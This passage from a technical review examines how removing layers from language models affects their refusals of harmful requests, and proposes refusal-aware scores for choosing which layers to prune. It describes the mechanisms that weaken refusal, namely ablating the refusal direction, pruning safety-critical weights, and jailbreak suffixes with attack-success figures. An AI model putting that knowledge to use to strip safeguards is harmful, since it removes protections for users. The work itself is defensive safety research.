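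They repeated the test with LaCo, which merges layers, and describe it as much more stable. For merges of up to three layers, this is clearly true of Qwen3-8B, where Wikipedia text and MATH500 give two of the same three layers and differ only in whether the other is layer 29 or layer 32. It is less true of Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 30 comes first with both texts, but for a merge of two layers, Wikipedia adds layer 15 and MATH500 adds layer 27. This shift from the middle of the stack to near the top is larger than any that changing the text caused with block influence in the same model.

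The choice of calibration data matters more when a layer's score is based on the model's answers than when it is based on cosine similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues found that cosine scores were similar across ten datasets, as an earlier study had reported, but that the accuracy lost by removing a layer varied. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. The apparent stability of redundancy across datasets, which is the main support for the structural view, may therefore be partly due to measuring it by cosine similarity.

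Adding harmful prompts to a similarity score could therefore leave the cut unchanged in some models. Mixing the prompts with ordinary text makes a change less likely still, because block influence is an average over tokens. If a share $p$ of the calibration tokens comes from harmful prompts, layer $l$ scores

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = (1-p)\,\mathrm{BI}_l^{\text{general}} + p\,\mathrm{BI}_l^{\text{harmful}}.$$

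Suppose layer A scores lower than layer B on general text, by a gap $g$, and would therefore be deleted first. If harmful prompts make up a fraction $p$ of the calibration tokens, B is deleted instead only if A outscores B on those prompts by more than $g(1-p)/p$, which is nine times the original gap when $p = 0.1$. By the same arithmetic, any mixture of books and mathematics would still delete layers 22 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, since either text alone selects those layers. Harmful prompts are a different kind of text and could select different layers, but these experiments did not include any.

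### Changing only the measure of damage

The way damage is measured can change which layers seem important, even when the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods used the likelihood the model gave to possible answers or continuations, and the third had the model write its answer. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much under the likelihood methods, but when the models had to write their answers, removing a middle or late layer also lowered scores substantially.

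The difference matters for the late layers that similarity scores tend to select. Song, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write out its solutions to GSM8K problems and found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 sharply reduced accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Block influence computed on books ranks layer 23 as the ninth layer to delete from that model. When Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B by block influence, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, which takes thousands of tokens of reasoning, collapsed after they removed one layer.

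A refusal score could likewise be based on either the likelihood of a standard refusal or the number of refusals among replies the model writes. Likelihood takes less compute to measure and might work better for refusal than for mathematics, since Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens largely decide whether a chat model refuses. But it would not detect the failure of a model that still gives high probability to the opening words of a refusal and then writes nonsense or goes on to help.

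### How much calibration text is needed

Using more calibration text does not reliably improve pruning by block influence. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using between 1 and 50 calibration samples, then fine-tuned each pruned model with LoRA. When they chose layers by block influence, average accuracy on eight tests stayed between 40% and 43%. Perplexity on WikiText-2 showed no steady trend, ranging from 43.5 with five samples to 59.7 with fifty.

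The Taylor score was more sensitive to the number of calibration samples. It chose the same layers with 1, 5 or 10 samples and a different set with 30 or 50, and accuracy rose from 36% to 55%. The size of that increase is doubtful, because the paper's main results give 48% for what appears to be the same ten-sample setting. Even so, a gradient-based refusal score computed on a handful of harmful prompts might choose different layers if more prompts were added.

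*Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, a 2026 paper with its own layer-scoring method, offers some support for the structural view. Its appendix reports that results were similar across calibration texts after mild pruning and differed only after heavier pruning. Using 50 or 100 samples instead of 10 delayed the damage somewhat under moderate pruning. The texts it names, WikiText-2 and C4, are both general prose, so they differ much less from each other than harmful requests would from either.

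Calibration data can change the choice of layers without improving it. When Lu and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deleting the last layers in order, which uses no calibration data, worked better than every data-based score they tried. Accuracy after healing was 52.7% with this method, compared with 48.0% for the Taylor score, 47.7% for perplexity and 40.8% for block influence.

### Why single-layer scores do not add up

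Most scores rate layers one at a time, but pruning removes several together. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the increase in loss from removing the set $S$. For two layers $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}).$$

$I_{ij}$ is usually nonzero, because each deletion changes the input to the layers above. This means damage isn't additive, so deleting the layers with the lowest separate scores may not be the best choice. *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (2026) reports the same problem in image encoders.

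Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured these interactions in four models. They divided each model's layers into pairs and tested the removal of every possible set of up to six pairs (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in total. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error from adding up the damage each pair caused when removed alone was 7% of the average total damage when two pairs were removed, and 25% when six were. In Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 21% to 50%.

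Removing two nearby groups of layers usually did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This excess shrank as the distance between the groups grew, and almost disappeared beyond about ten layers. For a few critical groups, mostly at the bottom of the stack, the combined damage was less than the sum. Removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity, so removing another could add little to the damage.

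One-shot scores tend to select neighbouring layers, and the damage that these scores don't measure is greatest when neighbours are removed together. With four groups removed, one-shot selection gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible for Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it for Gemma-3-4B. When four or more groups were removed, the best choice always split the removed layers into two or three separate runs. These gaps are much larger than the small gains from search that Kim, Yun and colleagues found in the Llama models, though they did not test Gemma.

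Attempts to fix this by adding pairwise interactions to the score have had mixed results. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) reports that constrained binary optimisation, which includes such terms, helps most when many layers are removed. In tests by Kim, Yun and colleagues, an adapted version of that method left Qwen3-8B with a perplexity of 120 after nine layers were removed, compared with 32 for one-shot removal. Su and colleagues found that a purely pairwise model can fail badly because it counts the overlap between two critical groups in favour of deleting both.

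The best choice of layers to remove also depends on how the model is repaired afterwards. Su and colleagues tested a repair without training, in which a fitted linear map replaces each run of deleted layers. One map can account for much of the interaction between the layers in a run, so the best choice became a single block, sometimes with one more run elsewhere. Choosing layers on the unrepaired model and then repairing it gave a perplexity 5% to 33% higher than the best repaired result. Fine-tuning is a different kind of repair, but this finding is a reason to test a refusal-aware choice of layers after fine-tuning as well as before.

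Because layers interact, a score that tests each layer alone could miss their role in refusal, even if the calibration data consisted entirely of harmful prompts. Suppose two layers each add 10 units along the refusal direction, no other layer contributes, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 10. Removing either layer alone changes no replies, so both would appear harmless to delete under a score that counts lost refusals. A one-shot method could then remove both, and the model would stop refusing. Recomputing the score after each deletion would avoid this, because once one layer is gone, removing the other would end all refusals.

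## Importance scores that include refusal and harmfulness data

No published depth-pruning method appears to choose whole layers by their effect on refusal. The closest methods score single weights or the channels inside a layer, and *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) prunes the small adapter matrices that fine-tuning adds, not the model's own layers. Anyone who wants a refusal-aware layer score therefore has to build one from published parts. There are at least three ways: mix harmful prompts into a similarity score, measure how much each layer adds along the refusal direction, or skip each layer and measure how much refusal falls. Nobody seems to have compared any of these with an ordinary score for choosing which layers to delete, so the arguments for them rely on arithmetic and on evidence from other kinds of pruning.

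### Mixing harmful prompts into block influence

A mixed-data score is ordinary block influence computed on a blend of general text and harmful prompts. It needs no new code, but the general text can drown out the harmful prompts. Suppose a harm-sensitive layer scores 0.05 on harmful prompts and 0.005 on everything else, while a rival layer scores 0.02 on both. If harmful prompts supply a share $p$ of the tokens, the harm-sensitive layer scores

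$$0.05\,p + 0.005\,(1-p) = 0.005 + 0.045\,p.$$

| Share of harmful prompts | Harm-sensitive layer | Rival layer | Layer deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00545 | 0.02 | Harm-sensitive |
| 1 in 6 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | Harm-sensitive |
| 1 in 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Tie |
| 50% | 0.0275 | 0.02 | Rival |

A token sprinkling of harmful prompts changes nothing here, although the harm-sensitive layer reacts ten times as strongly to them as to other text.

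Dhoka and colleagues used a score of this kind. They computed block influence on 126 examples, 21 from each of their six pools of healing data, with replies written by the unpruned model. The safety pool mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones, so harmful prompts made up less than a sixth of the examples. In the table above, the harm-sensitive layer would be pruned even if they made up a full sixth. All four models refused far fewer unsafe prompts after pruning, but the experiment had no arm without the safety pool, so the 21 safety examples may have changed which layers were removed, prevented a larger loss of refusals, or had no effect.

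Increasing the share of harmful prompts fixes only the dilution. A layer with a small update, such as layer A in the earlier example, still scores low even if every calibration prompt is harmful. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general form of this problem by weighting block influence with a map that carries a change at one layer forward to the final residual stream. In models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with equal numbers of layers removed, this raised accuracy by up to 19 points over plain block influence and increased perplexity less. Computed on harmful prompts, such a score could detect a small update that later layers amplify, but it would still count a change in refusal like any other change in the output.

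### Measuring what a layer adds along the refusal direction

A contrastive score asks how much a layer does to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Let $D_+$ be a set of harmful prompts, $D_-$ a set of harmless ones, and $x_l(q)$ the residual stream entering layer $l$ at the last template token of prompt $q$. The separation along the refusal direction $\hat r$ is

$$s_l = \mathbb{E}_{q\in D_+}\!\left[\hat r^{\top}x_l(q)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q\in D_-}\!\left[\hat r^{\top}x_l(q)\right].$$

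Because a layer adds its output to the stream, its own contribution is the increase in separation across it:

$$C_l = s_{l+1}-s_l = \mathbb{E}_{D_+}\!\left[\hat r^{\top}f_l(x_l)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_-}\!\left[\hat r^{\top}f_l(x_l)\right].$$

Pruning would remove the layers with the smallest $C_l$ first. The last template token is the same for every prompt, and in most current models its embedding is too, so $s_0$ is zero. The contributions then add up to the final separation $s_L$, and $C_l/s_L$ is the share that layer $l$ contributes directly. One forward pass over each prompt set is enough to score every layer.

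Published methods measure similar quantities for other purposes. *RAS* (2026) computes a refusal direction at each layer and the average cosine similarity between the residual stream and that direction, then subtracts the average for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones. The difference includes the effects of all earlier layers, so a pruning score should use its increase from one layer to the next. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) chooses layers for fine-tuning using an increase of this kind, $g(l)-g(l-1)$, where $g$ measures how far apart harmful and benign prompts lie. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses 100 matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts to measure recognition of harm in the attention updates and the writing of refusal in the MLP updates. The number and position of the layers it selects vary between models, which is evidence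 against protecting a fixed list of layers.

$C_l$ misses layers that contribute to refusal without writing along $\hat r$. Suppose an early layer detects harm and writes that information along another direction, and a later layer reads it and adds 10 units along $\hat r$. The early layer's $C_l$ is 0 and the later layer's is 10, even though deleting either layer removes all 10 units. The evidence that recognition comes before refusal suggests this could happen in real models.

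The score also assumes that refusal depends on $\hat r$ in the model being scored, but the strength of that dependence varies between models. Azizi and colleagues removed $\hat r$ from three looped models running at full depth. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.950 to 0.130 in Ouro-1.4B, from 0.980 to 0.750 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and only from 0.950 to 0.890 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a layer could therefore contribute a great deal along $\hat r$ and still have little effect on refusal. It would be sensible to run this ablation test before trusting a ranking by $C_l$.

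### Skipping a layer and counting lost refusals

The direct approach is to run the model without layer $l$ and measure how far its refusal gap falls:

$$K_l = G - G_{-l} = (H-O) - (H_{-l}-O_{-l}).$$

This skip test would identify the early layer that detects harm, because skipping that layer stops the refusals whatever direction it writes along. However, the model has to answer every prompt once for each layer, and a person or an automated judge has to assess the answers. The result is also noisy. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a refusal rate of 0.8 and an over-refusal rate of 0.1, the standard error of the gap between the two rates is 0.05. Using the same prompts for every layer reduces the noise in comparisons, but differences of a few percentage points between layers would still mean little.

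A cheaper version compares the probabilities of two fixed openings. For a prompt $q$, let $y_r$ be a standard refusal and $y_c$ a compliant opening of similar length. The margin is

$$m(q) = \log p(y_r\mid q) - \log p(y_c\mid q),$$

and the score is the fall in the difference between the average margins on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$K'_l = \left(\mathbb{E}_{D_+}[m]-\mathbb{E}_{D_-}[m]\right) - \left(\mathbb{E}_{D_+}[m_{-l}]-\mathbb{E}_{D_-}[m_{-l}]\right).$$

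The margin changes smoothly, so it can reveal damage before any written answer flips. But the average margin can fall a long way because the model has become slightly less certain about a few prompts it was sure to refuse. Useful checks are the share of prompts whose margin changes sign and a sample of written answers.

Li, Li and colleagues, who scale weights, and Zong and colleagues, who transplant MLPs, also rank parts of a model by their effect on refusal, but neither group deletes a layer in these experiments.

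### Combining refusal with capability

A layer that hardly affects refusal may be essential for grammar, so a refusal score alone is not enough to decide which layers to remove. In tests by Kim, Yun and colleagues, choosing layers using only commonsense questions made Qwen3-8B's perplexity much worse.

One option is a weighted sum. Let $A_l$ be a capability score, such as the rise in loss on general text when layer $l$ is missing, and let $R_l$ be $C_l$, $K_l$ or $K'_l$. The two come in different units, so each needs standardising first:

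$$T_l = z(A_l) + \lambda\, z(R_l),$$

where $z$ subtracts the mean over layers and divides by the standard deviation. The weight $\lambda$ then sets the exchange rate. A layer that is 1.5 standard deviations below average for capability and one above average for refusal scores $-0.5$ when $\lambda=1$, and goes before a layer that is average on both. When $\lambda=2$ it scores $+0.5$ and stays. Nothing in the data says which $\lambda$ is right. A few extreme layers, usually at the two ends of the stack, can also inflate the standard deviation and flatten the differences among the rest, so it is better to exempt those layers before standardising.

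The alternative is a constraint. Using the subset notation of Kim, Yun and colleagues, we look for

$$S^*=\arg\min_{|S|=M}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};f_{-S})\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(f_{-S})\ge h,\;\; O(f_{-S})\le o.$$

Among the cuts that keep refusal of harmful prompts above $h$ and refusal of harmless prompts below $o$, we choose the one that damages general ability least. A gain in general ability then can't compensate for breaking either limit. Separate limits are safer than a single limit on the gap between the two refusal rates, because a model that refuses every harmful prompt and a quarter of harmless ones has the same gap, 0.75, as a model that refuses three-quarters of harmful prompts and no harmless ones. If no cut of $M$ layers satisfies both limits, the developer has to remove fewer layers or rely on repair. Because layers interact, the limits have to apply to the whole cut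 rather than to a sum of single-layer scores.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SliMOO*, offer the closest template for carrying this out. They start from a failure of block influence in Llama-3.1-70B. With a quarter of the layers gone, MMLU fell only from 78.51 to 77.79, while GSM8K fell from 80.82 to 12.74 and a coding test from 51.83 to 18.29. Their method removes one layer at a time and measures the damage separately for each of four kinds of text: web pages, commonsense questions, mathematics and code. For task $t$ and a set $S$ of removed layers, the damage is

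$$F_t(S)=\frac{1}{\eta_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{-S}\right)\right],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the pruned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\eta_t$ is the original model's average uncertainty (entropy) on the same tokens. A layer's overall importance is then its largest score on any task,

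$$\hat I_l = \max_t F_t(\{l\}),$$

so a layer that is critical to a single task gets protection even if the other three can spare it. This also avoids the dilution problem, because no average is taken over tasks.

An evolutionary search then tests complete sets of layers to remove and keeps each set that no other set matches or beats on every task. On Llama-3.1-70B with a quarter of the layers removed, the average mathematics score was 34.40%, compared with 24.33% for the strongest baseline, and the code score was 39.14%, compared with 35.03%. The baselines that needed calibration data had only web text in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from the data rather than the search.

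Refusal could enter this scheme as a fifth task, with harmful prompts and the original model's replies as its text. Computing the divergence doesn't require a refusal classifier. Refusals tend to begin with predictable words, so $\eta_t$ would probably be small and the same shift in probabilities would count for more than on web text. However, the objective rewards fidelity to the original model, including its mistakes. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, refuses half of all harmless borderline prompts. If the task included such prompts, a pruned version that refused fewer of them would count as damaged.

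*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* applies a constraint within layers. Its method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, prunes the input channels of two matrices in each layer and chooses the channels afresh for each batch of inputs. It first records how active each channel is on harmful and on benign prompts. When a new input resembles the harmful record more closely than the benign one, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then selects the other channels to keep by ordinary importance. In the experiments, it reserved 30% of all channels for the first group, which is about three-sevenths of the surviving channels when 30% are pruned.

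Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts under this rule, compared with 38% without the reserve and 32% with random channel pruning. The size of the benefit on other measures is less certain, because the figures in the paper's text differ from those in its results table. The share of prompts wrongly accepted is 21.6% with the reserve and 35.3% without it in the text, but 25.4% and 31.3% in the table. The rule also selects channels that are active on harmful prompts without comparing their activity on other prompts, so part of the reserve may go to channels that are highly active on all prompts.

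Only the quota carries over to depth pruning. The method can reserve many channels for refusal because it does so only for inputs that look harmful, and harmless inputs keep the channels that serve them best. Depth pruning removes a layer for every input, so keeping a layer for refusal means removing another one even when the input is harmless.

### Evidence from weight pruning

Scoring weights separately for safety and usefulness goes back to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They used pruning scores to find which parts of a chat model its refusals depend on, computing the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on general instructions. About 3% of the model's weights ranked high on refusals but not on instructions, and removing them compromised the model's safety. Pruning whole layers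 can't separate the two kinds of weights this finely, because each layer contains millions of both.

Chhabra and Khalili used the same two kinds of data to prune Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda. Wanda scores the weight $W_{ij}$ by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives on the calibration text,

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

and the experiment set half of the weights to zero. The refusal data consisted of harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, with refusals written by Llama 2. The general data was Alpaca without its safety-related prompts. The table shows how often the pruned models failed to refuse when the request carried an adversarial suffix (a string of text designed to break refusal), their average accuracy on five language tests, and the cosine similarity between their refusal direction and the original one.

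| Model | Calibration data | Attack success with suffix | Average accuracy | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unpruned | 0.09 | – | 1 |
| | Refusals | 0.13 | 59.5% | 0.351 |
| | Alpaca | 0.24 | 61.2% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3 8B | unpruned | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| | Refusals | 0.04 | 61.4% | 0.732 |
| | Alpaca | 0.13 | 61.7% | 0.902 |

Calibrating on refusals removed most of the rise in attack success in both models. It lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points in Llama 2 and 0.3 points in Llama 3, although accuracy fell more on some tests, such as 4.5 points on a set of science questions in Llama 2. This is the clearest evidence that refusal data can help a pruning score, since only the data differed.

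The test is also favourable because the calibration and test prompts both came from AdvBench. The test set had only 100 prompts, and if we treat them as independent, the rates for the two calibration sets differ by about two standard errors in each model. There was little benefit on plain harmful requests, where attack success was 0.17 for both versions of Llama 2, and 0.01 against 0.04 for Llama 3. A phrase matcher scored the replies, and the safety figures cover harmful prompts only.

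The last column shows that the safer model in each pair of Wanda models has the more altered refusal direction. This doesn't fit well with Chhabra and Khalili's explanation, which attributes the loss of safety after pruning to the change in that direction. They point out that quantized models keep both their safety and a direction almost identical to the original (similarity of 0.99 or more). The measurement method may partly explain the mismatch. The procedure picks the best direction in each model from many layers and token positions, and in three of the four Wanda models it picked a different layer or position from the one in the unpruned model. Two directions from different places can have a low cosine similarity even if refusal works in much the same way. Whether or not it does, similarity to the original direction is a poor proxy for refusal, and a layer score designed to preserve it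 could protect the wrong layers.

Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, built a contrastive score for weights. They ran the same inputs with and without a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful content, and measured how much more active each input channel $j$ became:

$$S_j=\lVert A_j^{\text{with}}\rVert_2^2-\lVert A_j^{\text{without}}\rVert_2^2,\qquad \text{score}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\sqrt{\max(S_j,0)}.$$

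The method prunes low-scoring weights first. With half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat removed and no safety prompt, a safety classifier rated 91.6% of the model's replies to 2,250 jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 69.6% for the unpruned model and 75.2% for Wanda. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 66.9% on one language test and from 33.2% to 28.8% on another. Because the score preserves existing responses to safety cues, it can do little for a model that barely has any. In Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, the method raised the share of safe replies only from 5.4% to 6.3% without the safety prompt, and lowered it from 13.0% to 8.2% with the prompt.

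Some contrastive methods have the opposite aim. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) divides each parameter's importance for unsafe output by its importance for safe output, and removes the parameters with the highest ratios. Raw values are not comparable across layers, which is also a problem for weighted sums of layer scores, so the method standardises the ratios within each component.

In an adversarial setting, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) found that calibrating on refusals helped under the pruning method SparseGPT, but it reduced utility and was not reliable protection by itself. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) suggests why the choice of pruning method matters. Wanda uses calibration data only to choose which weights to remove, whereas SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the weights that remain. Depth pruning without healing also uses the data only to choose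 what to remove, and it has far fewer options. There are about 10.5 million ways to delete eight of 32 layers, a tiny number compared with the ways to zero half of seven billion weights. A gain from refusal data under Wanda is therefore encouraging for depth pruning, but the gain may be smaller when whole layers are removed.

### Over-refusal and narrow prompt sets

A score computed only on harmful prompts can favour a model that refuses everything. For example, if skipping a layer raises refusal of harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.95 and refusal of harmless ones from 0.05 to 0.40, such a score would count the skip as an improvement. But the gap between the two refusal rates falls from 0.85 to 0.55, which makes the layer one of those most worth keeping. $C_l$, $K_l$ and $K'_l$ therefore all subtract a term for harmless prompts.

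Subtraction does not remove the risk entirely, because the refusal direction may also push harmless prompts towards refusal. Azizi and colleagues added the direction back to their looped models. In one checkpoint, this raised refusal of harmful prompts from 0.320 to 0.910. In the other two, it raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts.

Experiments by Li, Wang and Duan show that a safety score can rise for the wrong reason. Their safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the safety prompt used for calibration with "You are a helpful assistant" and pruned half the weights of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The control scored 100% and 99.8% on the safety tests, as good as the version calibrated with the safety prompt. But it correctly answered only 68.9% of questions about text in images, compared with 81.4%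 for the other version. They conclude that the control looked safe largely because it had lost capacity. When they removed only 20% of the weights from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, the safety prompt did make a difference, and the model scored 99.0% on one safety benchmark instead of 75.6%.

The choice of harmless prompts matters. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* leaves out harmless prompts that the model already refuses, so that it can compare two clean classes. Li, Li and colleagues use these borderline prompts. For pruning, it makes sense to include both ordinary and borderline harmless prompts and record them separately. Ordinary prompts show whether the model has begun to refuse everything, and borderline prompts show whether it has stopped distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that use similar words.

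Overfitting is the other objection, and the evidence on it is mixed. *RAS* repeated its layer-by-layer analysis of a Llama model with five different sets of prompts and found similar curves each time, with the stable region of late layers in the same place. This is some reassurance that a contrastive score does not overfit to its prompts. However, Li, Wang and Duan found that calibrating on a focused safety benchmark gave high safety on that benchmark but made the outcome sensitive to the amount of pruning and the particular sample, while a varied set of images gave steadier results. When they raised the number of calibration samples from 2 to 512, safety peaked at about 64 and then slowly declined. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found distinct refusal directions for different kinds of refusal, so a set made up only of requests for weapons and malware might select layers that contribute little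 to refusing requests about self-harm or privacy. Holding out whole categories of harm, and not just individual prompts, when testing the pruned model would help guard against this.

### Whether healing makes the choice unimportant

The strongest practical argument against a refusal-aware score is that healing may make it unnecessary. Gromov and colleagues found that, after healing, pruning by angular distance performed about as well as simply cutting the deepest layers. If healing evens out differences in general ability, it might do the same for refusal, especially since Dhoka and colleagues largely restored their safety score by healing on data that included refusals. A developer who already plans to include a few hundred refusals in the healing data might gain little by also including them in the score.

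Repairs that need little compute do not always make up for a poor choice of layers, though. Su and colleagues also tested ReplaceMe, the published method behind their linear-map repair, which picks the block of layers by cosine similarity. After the same repair, its choices gave a perplexity 11% to 189% above the best available. With 12 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B removed, the repaired perplexity was 94.0 for ReplaceMe's block and 35.1 for the best set, compared with 13.7 for the full model. However, a linear map can repair much less than fine-tuning can, and perplexity does not measure refusal.

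Su and colleagues respond by accounting for the repair when they select layers. Like SLEB, their search removes one layer at a time, but it scores each candidate after fitting the linear maps that repair it. The search can use any loss as its objective. When they used the probability of correct answers on 200 training questions per task, the selected models were up to 25 points more accurate than models chosen by ReplaceMe's criterion from the same data. The refusal margin could replace that objective or act as a limit alongside it. The search would then keep a layer to protect refusals only if the repair could not restore them without it.

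Fine-tuning every candidate would take far too much compute, but a developer could fine-tune two of them, the cut chosen for ability alone and the cut chosen with a refusal limit. If both recover the same refusal gap after the same healing, the score based on ability alone is enough. The result will probably depend on the healing data. Web text such as C4 gives a model almost no practice in refusing, so the refusal behaviour that survives the cut matters more than it would if the healing data included refusals.

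## What healing by fine-tuning restores

Most healing data is web text or general instructions, which contain few examples of refusal. Dhoka and colleagues added such examples, and all four of their small models then refused most unsafe prompts again. When they healed one of these models without the added examples, it regained most of its ability to tell unsafe prompts from benign ones but refused only half of the unsafe ones.

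### Healing on web text

Gromov and colleagues healed each pruned model with 5,000 training steps on C4, using 16 sequences of text per step. They put the low-rank adapters on the MLPs alone and left attention as it was. An adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where training changes only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, and it ranged from 2 for Llama-2-7B to 64 for most of the other models. At rank 2, a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 has about 30,000 trainable numbers instead of 45 million.

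This fine-tuning minimises the average next-token loss on web pages. Web pages almost never contain a user's harmful request followed by an assistant's refusal, so making the model more likely to refuse such requests barely lowers the loss.

Healing on web text could help refusal indirectly. If the layers above the cut still have the weights they need to produce a refusal, training that brings their input closer to what it was before pruning might restore refusals, even if the training data contains none. Gromov and colleagues favour this view of healing in general. They found that two ways of choosing which layers to prune gave similar results after healing, and they take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the damage at the cut rather than teaching the model anything new.

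Gromov and colleagues also found that a healed model can predict web text almost as well as before while guessing at questions it used to answer. Healing brought the loss on held-out C4 text close to its original level in all seven models, and the healed loss rose slowly and steadily as they removed more layers. Accuracy on MMLU improved only modestly with healing and still fell abruptly to chance. They could not explain the difference and list it as an open problem. Refusal might be lost in the same way, but they could not have seen this because they pruned pretrained models, such as the base version of Llama-2, which had not been trained to refuse.

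### Fine-tuning on harmless instructions

Instruction data is closer than web text to how people use a chat model, but fine-tuning on it can weaken refusal. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that intact chat models were more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca. The choice of examples also affects safety. In 2025 experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, Llama 3's attack success rate varied with the selection of Alpaca examples.

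A likely reason is that nearly every reply in such a dataset starts by complying with the request. Training makes these openings more probable, and if the data contains no harmful prompts, the change can also affect replies to harmful requests. The first few tokens largely determine whether a chat model refuses, so a small shift in their probabilities can change the whole reply.

Pruning may make a model's refusals more vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Let $m$ be the log-odds that a model opens its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal instead of help, so that the probability of refusing is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $m=4$ in the intact model and $m=1$ in the pruned one, and that this fine-tuning lowers both by 2.

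| Model | Refusal before fine-tuning | Refusal after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 88% |
| Pruned | 73% | 27% |

With the same shift, the intact model loses 10 points and the pruned model loses 46. In practice, fine-tuning would also repair some of the pruning damage, which could raise $m$ again. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and this may well differ between models.

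### Healing on data that includes refusals

Dhoka and colleagues built six pools of healing data, covering structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general instructions. Each pool began with about 1,300 prompts from sources separate from the tests. The safety pool combined harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with harmless instructions from Alpaca.

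The unpruned model wrote all the target replies, and the pruned model learned to imitate them. Dhoka and colleagues discarded replies that failed an automatic check, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems or invalid JSON, but they describe no such check for the safety pool. The training examples could therefore include replies in which the unpruned model helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

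They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLPs of every remaining layer, and computed the loss only on the replies. A standard run used one million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Gromov and colleagues used. They compared several ways of dividing those tokens among the pools:

- The uniform mixture gave each pool a sixth.
- The damage-proportional mixture gave more to the abilities that had lost the largest share of their score.
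- The planned mixture came from 21 short trial runs, which the researchers used to predict how each ability would respond to more data. They chose the mixture with the highest predicted total retention.
- The capped plan was the same, except that it gave no credit for exceeding the unpruned model's score.

The trial runs used another 3.48 million tokens, so the researchers also ran the uniform mixture for 4.48 million tokens to match the planner's total. They repeated each of these runs with three random seeds.

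Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of unsafe XSTest prompts refused, followed by the percentage of benign ones. Dhoka and colleagues report the benign rates for every mixture. Most of the unsafe rates are calculated from their balanced scores, using $H = 2B - 1 + O$, and rounding could make them wrong by two or three points.

| Model | Uniform, 1M tokens | Uniform, 4.48M tokens | Damage-proportional | Planned | Capped plan |
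|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89 / 16 | 83 / 14 | 79 / 15 | 65 / 9 | 67 / 9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99 / 59 | 98 / 52 | 68 / 9 | 50 / 6 | same as planned |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 75 / 21 | 67 / 23 | 73 / 19 | 76 / 19 | 43 / 8 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 79 / 16 | 83 / 16 | 75 / 12 | 80 / 15 | 83 / 16 |

Before healing, the pruned models refused between 29% and 51% of unsafe prompts. Healing with one million tokens of the uniform mixture raised this to at least 75% in every model, although only about 167,000 of those tokens came from the safety pool.

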